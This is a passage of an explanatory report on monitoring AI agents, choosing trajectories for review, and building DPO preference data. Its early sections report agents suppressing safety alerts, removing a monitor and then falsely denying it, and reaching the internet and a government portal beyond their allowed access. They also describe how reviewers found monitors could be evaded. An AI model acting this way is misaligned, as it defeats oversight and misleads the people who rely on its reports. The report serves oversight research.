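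In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The team could investigate while the training run was still under way, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen containment, and resumed on 1 October.

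This case is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors and staff had no advance notice that there was anything to find, and a person had to notice the alert and respond to it. However, it arose during frontier training, the only traffic for which OpenAI pages staff around the clock. The same flag on an internal coding agent would have reached people more slowly. The monitors also did not prevent the access, and the agent may have been online for up to 15 minutes before the flag.

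One success also isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, because OpenAI's account would leave out any escape that the monitors missed until somebody found it another way, which can take a long time. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that OpenAI has also reported incidents in which its agents hacked into or meddled with US government websites. OpenAI learned only in August that in June its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people.

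Some of the difference between months and minutes probably reflects improvements in monitoring over the summer, since OpenAI expanded the system after July. But the two incidents happened in different circumstances, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference came from better monitors and how much from where each incident happened.

Anthropic's evaluation incidents fit the same pattern as the Hugging Face case, since they occurred in traffic that Anthropic reviewed only through its 0.2% sample. Even if the sample had included one of them, the review would have come too late to stop it.

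So both companies monitored their cybersecurity evaluations less than their coding agents, although the models' task in these evaluations is to attack computers. This was probably because they expected the sandbox to contain whatever happened. OpenAI wrote in November that the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### Agents that weakened monitoring

In October, two agents at OpenAI weakened the monitoring while doing ordinary software work for staff rather than taking part in a hacking test.

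The first case, on 3 October, involved an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher had asked it to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack, and not to post anything there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent at first concluded that the ban on posting did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then reversed its decision and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

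That statement was true but badly misleading. It also shows why a developer has to check the whole path from the monitor to a person, since a measure of coverage would have counted these runs as monitored.

Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying code from one project to another. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the job, it passed on a looser version of that instruction, and the finished work left out the monitor. Astra reported the job as complete without mentioning this. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

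OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped the runs. By the time it published its account on 20 October, OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off for that software, though not for the agent itself.

OpenAI concluded that it had not properly enforced monitoring on the work that its agents start. It updated Auto-Review, a model that checks an internal coding agent's actions before they take effect, to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, which is a documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for each category of work. It plans to automatically terminate work that doesn't meet this requirement.

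OpenAI could not explain why the agents acted as they did. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company is considering whether the models followed their instructions too zealously or are inclined to avoid being monitored.

The first explanation fits the Slack case reasonably well, because the agent had a rule against messages and applied it too broadly. It fits the Astra case less well, because the user had not asked the agent to remove the monitor and the agent then denied having removed it. But a false denial doesn't prove an intent to evade monitoring. Agents also misreport ordinary work, and Astra might have denied removing any component that it had dropped by mistake.

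OpenAI plans to use paired evaluations to study why a model might remove a safety monitor. For example, it could give a model two versions of the same task, one with a safety monitor in the way and the other with an ordinary logging service. If the model removed both equally often, carelessness would be the better explanation, but removing the monitor more often would suggest that it treats monitoring differently. OpenAI also plans to restart agents many times from the same point to see whether the removal was a rare accident, and to examine the models' internal activity.

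Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that does not understand why monitoring matters. But a model inclined to evade monitoring could ignore those instructions or find another way around the monitor. OpenAI would then need to prevent the model from interfering with the monitor.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The October agents could see the software that handled monitoring. This affects how to interpret an earlier review at Anthropic, in which the reviewer was confident partly because the agents lacked knowledge of such software.

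David Rein of METR spent three weeks in early 2026 testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information, and its staff answered his questions. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR did not publish the report, but in May it released more detailed findings as part of a wider assessment of several AI companies.

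Rein found several ways in which an agent could have avoided, disabled or fooled the monitors. Anthropic fixed one bug in less than a day and had patched some of the other weaknesses by the time METR announced the exercise in March. Rein suspected that about 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. METR nevertheless judged that none of his findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

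Overall, he expected that if Anthropic's models were highly misaligned and attacked repeatedly, the monitoring would catch at least some attacks, probably within days or weeks. He thought it was much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, a hypothetical monitor with a 20% chance of catching each attack would catch at least one of ten independent attacks about 89% of the time, but would miss eight of the ten on average. Such a monitor could reveal that a model is untrustworthy without preventing serious damage.

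The models' own limitations provided much of the protection. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got about 19 right (59%), compared with 16 expected from guessing. A human researcher in the field got about 90% right on a random sample of 12. The models also proposed poor attacks of their own.

But Rein warned that a substantial part of his confidence depended on obscurity. He expected that a misaligned agent could get away with critical attacks if the agents always had the whole monitoring system in view or had trained on its code. The October cases came from a different company, and the agents did not need a clever plan, but the cases show that agents can come across monitoring code during routine work, so developers should not count on obscurity for long. Models have also improved since March.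 The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July found new vulnerabilities and coordinated their work over several days, though being able to break into servers doesn't mean they could also deceive a monitor.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on this exercise to assess whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. In Anthropic's case, Rein thought such a deployment would have been fragile and the agents of the time would probably have made a mistake that ended it.

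### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times reports that they worked under escort on devices that stayed on the premises.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had been able to say more about a separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated that, apart from the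 redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The monitoring summary has no such assurance, so readers cannot tell whether it includes the most serious findings. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future reviews.

The published findings include a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor, and a possible way for coding agents to act with all of their user's permissions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI: vulnerabilità nel sistema di monitoraggio AI* reports that two internal agent tools had no monitoring at all. This summary does not establish that any agent exploited the flaws.

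The reviewers also estimated that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The system failed to review some events during ordinary runs, so this finding doesn't depend on agents misbehaving.

OpenAI claimed 99.9% coverage in March, which leaves 0.1% unmonitored. A gap of 10% is a hundred times as large. The figures cover different months, so OpenAI's claim may have been correct at the time. The two sides may also have counted different things. A developer that counts every run connected to a monitor can report very high coverage even if the monitor never reads some parts of those runs.

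CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* gives another estimate from the review. Only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring. This estimate covers more than Codex and measures how much traffic the system was set up to monitor. The 10% gap concerns traffic that was supposed to be monitored, so simply adding or multiplying the two figures would not give a valid total. Both suggest that coverage was well below what a reader of the March announcement would have assumed.

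OpenAI replied that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards and that the findings had helped it strengthen the expanded system. METR and Redwood had assessed the version in use up to 21 July and had not checked the fixes. METR had said in a notice that every fix was complete, but corrected it on 29 October because one was still under way.

The reviewers recommended that OpenAI check agents at regular intervals instead of waiting for them to finish a task, separate the agents more securely from the monitoring system, and test that system periodically. They also advised OpenAI to confirm that monitoring takes place. OpenAI could do this by comparing the servers' record of every model request with the monitor's record of what it read. The same comparison would let an outsider check OpenAI's 18 November statement that it now monitors all internal deployments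 that use tools.

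## Studies of which trajectories to review

Even when a monitor reads every run, people can read only a few. Researchers have tested several ways of choosing which ones, mostly on benchmark runs rather than on customer or internal traffic. Choosing is hard with any of these methods because serious problems are rare.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions and 1,000 of them contain a problem. A detector with 90% recall flags 900 of the 1,000. If it also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless sessions, it raises 19,980 false alarms. Only 900 of its 20,880 flags are correct, a precision of 4.3%.

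This detector classifies 98% of sessions correctly, but its precision is low because harmless sessions outnumber problems by 999 to one. If 10,000 of the sessions had problems, its precision would be about 31%. A detector can therefore have high precision on a benchmark where half the runs fail and still produce mostly false alarms when a company uses it to look for rare misconduct.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents that invent information in industrial workflows, reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 20,880 flags would take one person 3,480 hours, or roughly two years of work.

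A second detector that reads only the flagged sessions can shorten the queue. One example would be a detector with 90% recall, a 5% false-alarm rate, and errors that are independent of the first detector's.

| | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 90% | 3,480 hours |
| Both detectors | 810 | 999 | 44.8% | 81% | About 300 hours |

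The company loses 90 real cases but avoids more than nine-tenths of the reading. Assuming that the detectors are independent is optimistic, though, because whatever caused a false alarm in the first may also cause one in the second. If the second detector wrongly confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, 9,990 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 7.5%. Correlation might also bring the number of lost real cases slightly below 90, because the second detector is more likely to catch a problem that was obvious enough for the first to catch.

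The second stage is usually a language model, which is expensive to run on long trajectories. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version that needs only one model call per trajectory. Simple rules first mark likely failures and shorten repetitive material so that an outline of the whole trajectory fits within a fixed length. The outline matters because the error messages in a log often do not point to the root cause.

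A model can also help reviewers read the remaining trajectories. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs by search agents averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, so Claude Opus 4.6 marked likely errors before four annotators read the runs. The annotators could correct or discard its suggestions. This saves time, but a reviewer who sees a suggestion first may accept it too easily. *Beyond Final Answers* avoided that risk by hiding the model's verdicts from its reviewers. A company could show suggestions in most reviews and hide them in a few, to check whether they change reviewers' conclusions.

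### Snowflake's flagged sessions

Snowflake, which sells a data platform, reports a similar precision from its own staff's use of agents. Its detector is meant to flag sessions in which someone directs an agent towards hacking or other unauthorised activity. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21, or 3.4%. They classed another 2 as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context, and found that the other 561 were authorised engineering or security work. Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be only 8%.

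Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The model's confidence did not reliably distinguish this work from real attacks. Snowflake now plans to give its reviewers and detector clearer evidence of who owns a system, what the user had permission to do and what effect the action had. Using a second stage to add this evidence is better than having another model review the same transcript, because the transcript may not show whether somebody authorised the work.

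Snowflake warns against reading these results as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector chose the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and some cases remained unresolved. The review also cannot measure recall, since it covered only flagged sessions. Snowflake cites an accuracy of 98.2% in its plans for a faster version, but a detector with high accuracy can still produce mostly false flags, as the hypothetical detector above does with about the same accuracy and 96% of its flags false.

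### Estimating what the detector missed

To estimate recall, a company has to review sessions that the detector did not flag. In the example, these 979,120 sessions contain the 100 problems that the first detector missed. A random 5% sample has 48,956 sessions and should include about five of the problems. Multiplying five by 20 gives an estimate of 100 missed problems. With 900 confirmed problems among the flagged sessions, the estimated recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

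The number of missed problems in the sample would vary by chance. About nine times in ten it would be between two and eight, so the company would estimate that it had missed between 40 and 160 in total and that recall was between 85% and 96%. That is precise enough to reveal a poor detector but not a small decline from one month to the next. If the company sampled only 0.5% of the unflagged sessions, it would have about a 61% chance of finding none of the 100 missed problems.

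People would also need about 8,160 hours to read all 48,956 sessions in the sample, more than twice as long as they would need to review every flag. OpenAI sends its random 5% to a model instead. If the company in the example ran its second detector on the sample, the detector would flag about 2,450 sessions, of which only four or five would be real problems. People would then spend more time on the audit than on the ordinary queue. The detector would also miss a tenth of the problems in the sample, so the company would have to raise its estimate to allow for them.

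Sampling the flags that the second detector dismissed is more productive. Those 19,071 flags contain 90 real problems, or about one in 212, compared with about one in 9,800 among sessions that the first detector passed over. People could read a random 5% of the dismissed flags in about 160 hours and would expect to find four or five real problems. Without this second sample, the company would not know how many good flags its second detector was dismissing.

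### Seven signals that need no model

The first stage has to use little compute because it covers all the traffic. Chen and colleagues designed their signals for this stage. The signals fall into three groups, based on whether they come from the conversation, the agent's actions or the surrounding systems.

| Group | Signal | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Misalignment | The user corrects the agent, rephrases a request or asks for clarification |
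| Interaction | Stagnation | The agent repeats itself, or the conversation runs unusually long |
| Interaction | Disengagement | The user asks for a person, complains or quits |
| Interaction | Satisfaction | The user thanks the agent or confirms that something worked |
| Execution | Failure | A tool call returns nothing useful, or the agent chooses an unsuitable action |
| Execution | Loop | The agent repeats a call, varies it without progress or cycles between tools |
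| Environment | Exhaustion | A service fails, a rate limit applies or the context window fills up |

The software detects most interaction signals by matching phrases in the user's messages, with some tolerance for typing errors. It also compares nearby messages, which can catch a user who rephrases a request without saying that anything is wrong. For execution signals, it classifies the result of each tool call and searches the sequence of calls for patterns. For exhaustion, it searches tool outputs for signs of an outside failure, such as a server error.

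Chen and colleagues give exact thresholds in the documentation for Plano, a gateway that computes the signals as messages pass through it. A loop requires at least three calls to the same tool, with identical or varying inputs, or at least three cycles between tools. The three identical lookups in the kettle example just meet this threshold. The phrase lists are mainly in English, so a company with customers in several languages may review too few complaints written in other languages.

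Chen and colleagues use exhaustion only for diagnosis, not for training. If the shop's payment service failed one afternoon and the shop trained on the affected runs as bad examples, the agent might learn to avoid refunds or to stop calling the payment tool.

Problems caused by an agent are sometimes hard to distinguish from those caused by its environment. An agent can hit a rate limit by making too many calls, or fill its context window by opening an enormous file. A rule that only matches the words "rate limit exceeded" doesn't show whether the agent caused the problem.

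The Plano documentation is also less cautious than the research paper. It describes failures as caused by the agent and attributes empty results to a bad query, which would be wrong in the kettle example. Plano also combines the signals into a quality score from 0 to 100, which the paper avoids. A team using Plano should use these labels to choose which runs to read, not to judge the runs.

### The τ-bench study

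To test the signals, Chen and colleagues selected 100 existing τ-bench runs with each of three methods. The first selected runs at random. The second selected conversations with at least ten user messages, on the reasonable guess that long conversations are more likely to have gone wrong. The third selected runs using a score that combined the interaction and execution signals.

Three annotators who knew agents well labelled all 300 runs in shuffled order, without knowing which method had selected each one. They judged a run informative if it contained enough evidence to suggest at least one way to improve the agent, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The last column below adjusts each result to the mix of failed and successful runs in the random sample.

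| Selection method | Failed runs out of 100 | Informative among failed runs | Informative among successful runs | Informative overall | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | 75.7% | 41.3% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| At least ten user messages | 70 | 84.3% | 50.0% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
| Signals | 52 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 82.0% | 77.6% |

Selecting runs by signals yields 82% informative runs, compared with 54% for random selection, or 1.52 times as many for the same amount of reading. Part of this gain comes from selecting more failures, which tend to be more informative whichever method finds them. If the selected runs were 37% failures and 63% successes, the signals would yield 0.37 × 96.2% + 0.63 × 66.7% = 77.6% informative runs. That is still about 1.44 times the rate for random selection, so most of the gain remains.

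The advantage over the length rule is less certain. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one (82% versus 74%) would occur by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.232). The gap grows to 15 percentage points after the adjustment, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval from about zero to 29 points.

The length rule also found more informative failures than the signals, 59 against 50. The signals did better overall because they found 32 informative successes, against 15 for the length rule. A team that mainly wants to read failures could therefore do well by sorting conversations by length, while the signals would help more in finding runs that succeeded despite a policy violation or inefficient tool use.

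The annotators often disagreed about which runs were informative. Their agreement was 0.477 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A majority judged 210 runs informative, but only 130 of those judgments were unanimous. For those 130 runs, the annotators mostly agreed on the main reason, with an AC1 of 0.829. They therefore disagreed mainly about how much evidence makes a run worth a developer's time, which different companies would also judge differently.

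The definition of "informative" also somewhat favours the signals, because a visible loop or complaint both triggers a signal and gives an annotator something to write down. This overlap remains even if annotators don't know how the trajectories were selected. A wrong answer that nobody challenges may trigger no signal and also look uninformative to an annotator who doesn't check the facts.

The study barely tested two parts of the scheme. Chen and colleagues intend the satisfaction signal to find good examples, but the annotators gave "success exemplar" as the main reason for only 2 of the 82 informative runs that the signals selected. The annotators never gave an external system failure as the main reason for any informative run in the study, so the results provide little evidence of how well the rules separate environment failures from the agent's own.

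The gain might be larger in production. In τ-bench's retail tasks, only 35% of the random runs were informative, against 78% of those the signals selected. In the airline tasks, between 86% and 96% of the runs each method selected were informative, which left little room for improvement. Most production traffic is probably closer to the retail case, since much of it consists of routine successes. But τ-bench's customers are simulated, and real ones may complain in ways that the phrase lists do not cover. Chen and colleagues also trained no model on the selected runs, so the study tests only whether the runs help a developer who reads them.

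### Detectors that predict failure

Other researchers ask whether a run is likely to fail, ideally before it ends. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, base their prediction on a run's worst moments. At each step, their method computes up to four numbers:

- how improbable the model found the words it wrote, leaving out common words and numbers;
- how closely the agent's message repeats a recent one;
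- how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the agent's call;
- how far the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message.

The risk of that step is the largest of these after weighting. The score for the run is (1 − w) × the average risk of its riskiest steps + w × the risk of the worst step, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the score uses only the riskiest steps, a short breakdown raises it even in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation.

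The repetition measure multiplies similarity in meaning by overlap in wording. An agent that checks ten different orders scores lower than one that gives the same refusal twice, because its messages are similar in meaning but differ in their details. Unlike the rules of Chen and colleagues, these comparisons need an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. The first measure also needs word probabilities from the agent's model, which some providers do not release. Without them, TRACER uses only the other three measures.

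Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER with three models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telephone support. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 0.5 by chance. TRACER's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, and it beat four other methods in all nine combinations of model and task type. This is useful for ordering a review queue, but many successful runs would still rank above failed ones.

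With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, 97.3% of failed runs crossed TRACER's warning threshold in the first fifth of the conversation. But Tayebati and colleagues give this result only for failed runs, and a low enough threshold would catch nearly all failures by flagging nearly every run. TRACER's AUROC for whole runs in this setting was 0.673, so any threshold that caught 97.3% of failures would also flag at least 31% of successes. The early scores may behave somewhat differently, but a company would need their false-alarm rate before letting the warnings interrupt a customer.

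Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, do report false alarms. They collected 2,183 runs by web agents on two benchmarks and computed 31 features from the logs, such as repeated actions and execution errors. They also asked the agent ten times at each step what it would do next and measured how much its answers varied. A simple statistical model then estimated whether the run would fail.

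When Pan and colleagues allowed the detector to stop 5% of successful runs by mistake, it caught about 23% to 24% of failures in time. When they allowed 20%, it caught about 44%. The detector did nearly as well with the log features alone as it did with the ten extra queries added. The best combination of features also matched or beat an earlier method that used the model's word probabilities. Some of these figures may be optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results.

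These rates can be useful when failure is common. If 300 of 1,000 web tasks fail, the detector would catch about 72 failures and wrongly stop 35 successes at the 5% setting, for a precision of 67%. But if only 1,000 of a million sessions had real problems, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.5%.

The way training steps were labelled had a large effect on the detector's accuracy. A run that fails at step 20 may have started well, so marking all its steps as failing trains the detector to flag sensible early steps. Pan and colleagues instead had a model find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and marked only the steps from that error onward as failing. At a fixed threshold, the detector would then have stopped 28% of successful runs, down from around 90%. On 150 runs that people also labelled, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 80% of the time.

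### One signal with opposite meanings

A rule that works for one agent may mislead a team that runs another. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The attempts came from 126 combinations of a language model and a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and workflow.

Runs with fewer errors were more likely to solve the task in 47 combinations and less likely in 48. Ma and colleagues suggest that the framework explains the difference. If an agent edits and tests code in quick succession, errors may show that it is checking and repairing its work, but if it explores at length before editing, a series of errors may mean that it is lost.

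Length was a much more consistent signal. Shorter runs were associated with success in 111 combinations and with failure in 4. Lower repetition was associated with success in 86 and with failure in 15. These results give some support to loop signals and to the length rule in the τ-bench study, where long conversations failed almost twice as often as random ones. However, the strength of the effect varied widely, so a team would still have to choose its own cutoff for a long run.

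The comparison is observational. Each combination solved a different set of tasks, so differences in difficulty might explain some of the reversals. Ma and colleagues also measured whether a feature predicts success, not whether a run is worth reading. A developer may learn something from a run with many errors whether or not it succeeds. Using the error count as a score is risky, because half of these combinations would then be scored higher when their work was worse.

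### Bad runs that pass the test

Selecting only failures leaves out runs that reached the right result for bad reasons. Suppose the refund agent gets three empty results, gives up on finding the order and pays the refund anyway. The customer was entitled to the money, so the database ends up correct and the run passes. But the agent would also have paid if the order had been too old to qualify for a refund.

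In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests. For each task, they merged successful runs into a map of known solutions. They then scored other runs by how well they matched the map and how sensibly they moved from exploring the code to changing and testing it. They classified 122 runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes".

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | What happened |
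|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent tried similar changes until one worked |
| Incomplete | 41 | The agent made a partial fix, and weak tests let it through |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick change and did not test it |
| Valid but unusual | 15 | The agent found a different legitimate solution |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent searched far more than the task required |

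The incomplete fixes are the most worrying because the software may still be faulty. Brute force produces a working result but may be dangerous when each attempt has consequences, as with payments. The 15 unusual solutions are not bad runs, and excluding them lowers the share to 9.4%.

Even that figure depends on the cutoff Sahoo and colleagues chose. They took the cutoff that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, then applied it to a different version of the score that gives every passing run ten extra points. The share also varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and ten tasks accounted for 63% of the Lucky Passes. The study shows that an agent can pass a task despite working poorly, but a company shouldn't expect the same 10.7% rate from its own agents.

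The method also needs several successful attempts at the same task, which benchmarks provide but customers rarely do. A company could still look for simpler signs, such as an agent changing something without checking the result, and add some of the successful trajectories that show them to its review queue.

### What each sampling method misses

Every selection method misses some kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar (2025) compare five methods in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a practical guide for developers that they updated in September 2026. They recommend exploring broadly at first, then selecting traces in a more targeted way as a team learns how its agent fails.

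| Method | What the team reads | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Runs with an equal chance of selection | Rare problems, unless the sample is large |
| Clustered | Examples from each group of similar runs | Problems unrelated to the features that define the groups |
| Outlier | Extremes, such as the slowest runs or those with most tool calls | Bad runs of ordinary speed and length |
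| Classifier | Runs that a model marks as likely failures | Failures of a kind that the model does not recognise |
| Complaint-based | Runs with negative feedback | Problems that users do not notice or report |

Like the signals, most of these methods would miss the polite but mistaken refusal that the customer never challenges. The run is short, so outlier sampling would not select it, and there is no complaint to flag it. Clustering by topic would group it with hundreds of proper refusals. A classifier might catch it, but only if someone had trained it to check refusals against purchase dates. Random sampling could find it without that knowledge, though perhaps only after many uninformative runs.

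Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random runs in every batch. They also describe using each new label to help choose the next runs to review. For example, after confirming one false refusal, a team would search for others. This can quickly build a collection of examples, but it can also lead the team to focus even more on problems it already knows about.

Reviewing a targeted sample helps find problems but does not directly show how common they are. Suppose the shop has 100,000 runs in a month and its signals flag 2,000. Reviewers read 100 flagged runs and find 40 bad ones, then read 200 random unflagged runs and find 2. Pooling the two samples would give an estimate of 14% bad runs. Scaling each sample to the group it came from gives an estimate of 800 bad runs among the flagged and 980 among the rest, or about 1.8% of the total.

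By this estimate, more than half of the bad runs are unflagged. But the estimate for unflagged runs is based on two cases, and the true number of bad runs among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 3,500. The shop would learn more about its overall failure rate by reading another 200 unflagged runs than another 200 flagged ones.

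## Turning a selected trajectory into training data

A flagged trajectory supplies at most one of the two continuations in a preference pair. In the refund run, the repeated lookup can serve as the worse continuation, but the shop still needs a better one from the same starting point, with the same instructions, messages and tool results.

### Where the better continuation comes from

A person can write the correction. The reviewer might have the agent reply that it cannot find the order and ask which email address the customer used. Writing corrections takes expert time, and the reviewer knows things that the agent did not. She has discovered that the tool strips leading zeros. A correction that works around this bug would teach the agent to guess at something it could not see. *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes a safeguard for corrections written by models. Several different models read the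 whole failed run and choose a branching point, but write the new reasoning and action using only the history before it. Human reviewers could follow the same rule.

A written correction also has to stop at its first tool call, because nobody knows what the tool would have returned. To find out, the shop must rebuild the situation and run the agent again. Rerunning it on the live system can fail or cause harm. An employee may have refunded the kettle by hand before the review, so the database would have changed, and a successful rerun might refund the customer twice. A rerun also can't undo any email the original agent sent.

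Saved copies of the environment avoid these problems. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) saves a restorable state immediately before each of the agent's decisions, along with the conversation so far and the tools visible to the agent. The model then proposes alternative actions from that state and continues from each of them. Because the model generates both the preferred and the rejected action, the data is on-policy, or nearly so. *TreeCUA* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate graphical interfaces, exploring several actions from the same screen. It discards any pair whose preferred action failed a check, which left about 16,000 pairs. This method suits simulated environments better than live ones, because saving something like a company's order database before every decision would be much harder.

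Chen and colleagues proposed "counterfactual continuations", which keep part of a selected run and replace what followed. *CIPO* (2026) shows one way to produce them. It changes a single action, executes the alternative from the same history and lets the same model finish the task. It branches at the first action that has a feasible alternative, if there is one. This rule is easy to automate, but the first action with an alternative may not be the one that went wrong.

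Such a pair can also get the wrong label by chance. Suppose asking for the email address leads to a correct refund 70% of the time, and repeating the lookup does so 50% of the time. If the shop runs each option once, the outcomes will differ in half the comparisons, and in 30% of those the worse action will appear better. Running each option several times makes this error less likely but uses more compute.

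Repairing a run takes less work when the recorded tool results stay fixed. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 120,000 attempts at simulated travel-planning tasks, of which only about 500 were fully correct. Many of the others contained sensible tool use and reasoning. The researchers kept the tool results fixed, gave feedback on the errors and allowed three rounds of repair, which produced about 9,000 passing runs. They then kept the 3,000 or so with full marks for reasoning and planning, to reduce the risk of training on runs that had gamed the checks. Such a repair can use only information that the original run retrieved. It could remove the false statement about the refund period but could not find the kettle order.

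The remaining option is to find a successful run of the same task. *EvoCUA* (2026) compares a failed run with a successful one to find the step where they diverged, then builds two kinds of preference pair from it. In the first, the preferred response is the correct action at that step. The second starts just after the mistake, and the preferred response is to stop and reconsider rather than continue blindly. This is useful because a trained agent will still make some mistakes.

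Matched runs are scarce outside benchmarks because two customers rarely bring the same order and the same problem. Even then, the tool or the policy may have changed between the runs, so the agent's choice may not explain the different result. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) obtained only 161 pairs from matched runs after removing duplicates and allowing at most five per task. An early version of that work paired responses under a bare system prompt, while the running agent received a much fuller one, and the agent's reward got worse at the same time. The starting point of a pair therefore has to include the agent's system prompt, even though customers never see it.

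### The DPO loss

Once the shop has a pair, direct preference optimisation converts it into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* is, for one pair:

Loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − ln( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the starting point, which here means everything in the agent's context before the two continuations diverge;
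- y⁺ is the better continuation and y⁻ is the worse one;
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to continuation y after x;
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same continuation;
- β is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences from the reference model;
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1;
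- ln is the natural logarithm.

The two terms inside the square brackets are log-ratios. Each is positive if the model is more likely than the reference to write that continuation, and negative if it is less likely. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the better continuation and −1 for the worse one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the better continuation and 0.37 times as likely to write the worse one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.554. If the model started as a copy of the reference, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.693, so training has reduced the loss on this pair.

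A pair also has less influence on training once the model orders it correctly. Its weight is σ of the negative margin, which has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43 in this example. If the log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.554, although the model would then be less likely than before to write the better continuation. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask for the email address more often, so the shop has to run the agent to check.

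The derivation also shows why both continuations need the same starting point, x. Rafailov and colleagues begin with reinforcement learning in which a penalty, scaled by β, keeps the model close to the reference. For the best model under that objective, a continuation's reward equals β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on x. That term cancels when two continuations share x. It would not cancel if one came from a customer with an order number and the other from a customer without one, and the loss would then include a difference between the customers' situations as if it were a difference between the agent's choices.

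The standard procedure also samples both continuations from the reference model. A team that uses last year's logs or human-written corrections departs from this. If the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training a reference model to imitate the preferred continuations, which reduces the mismatch between the two models. They tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Long runs with tools raise problems that those tests did not cover.

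### Tool results and unequal lengths

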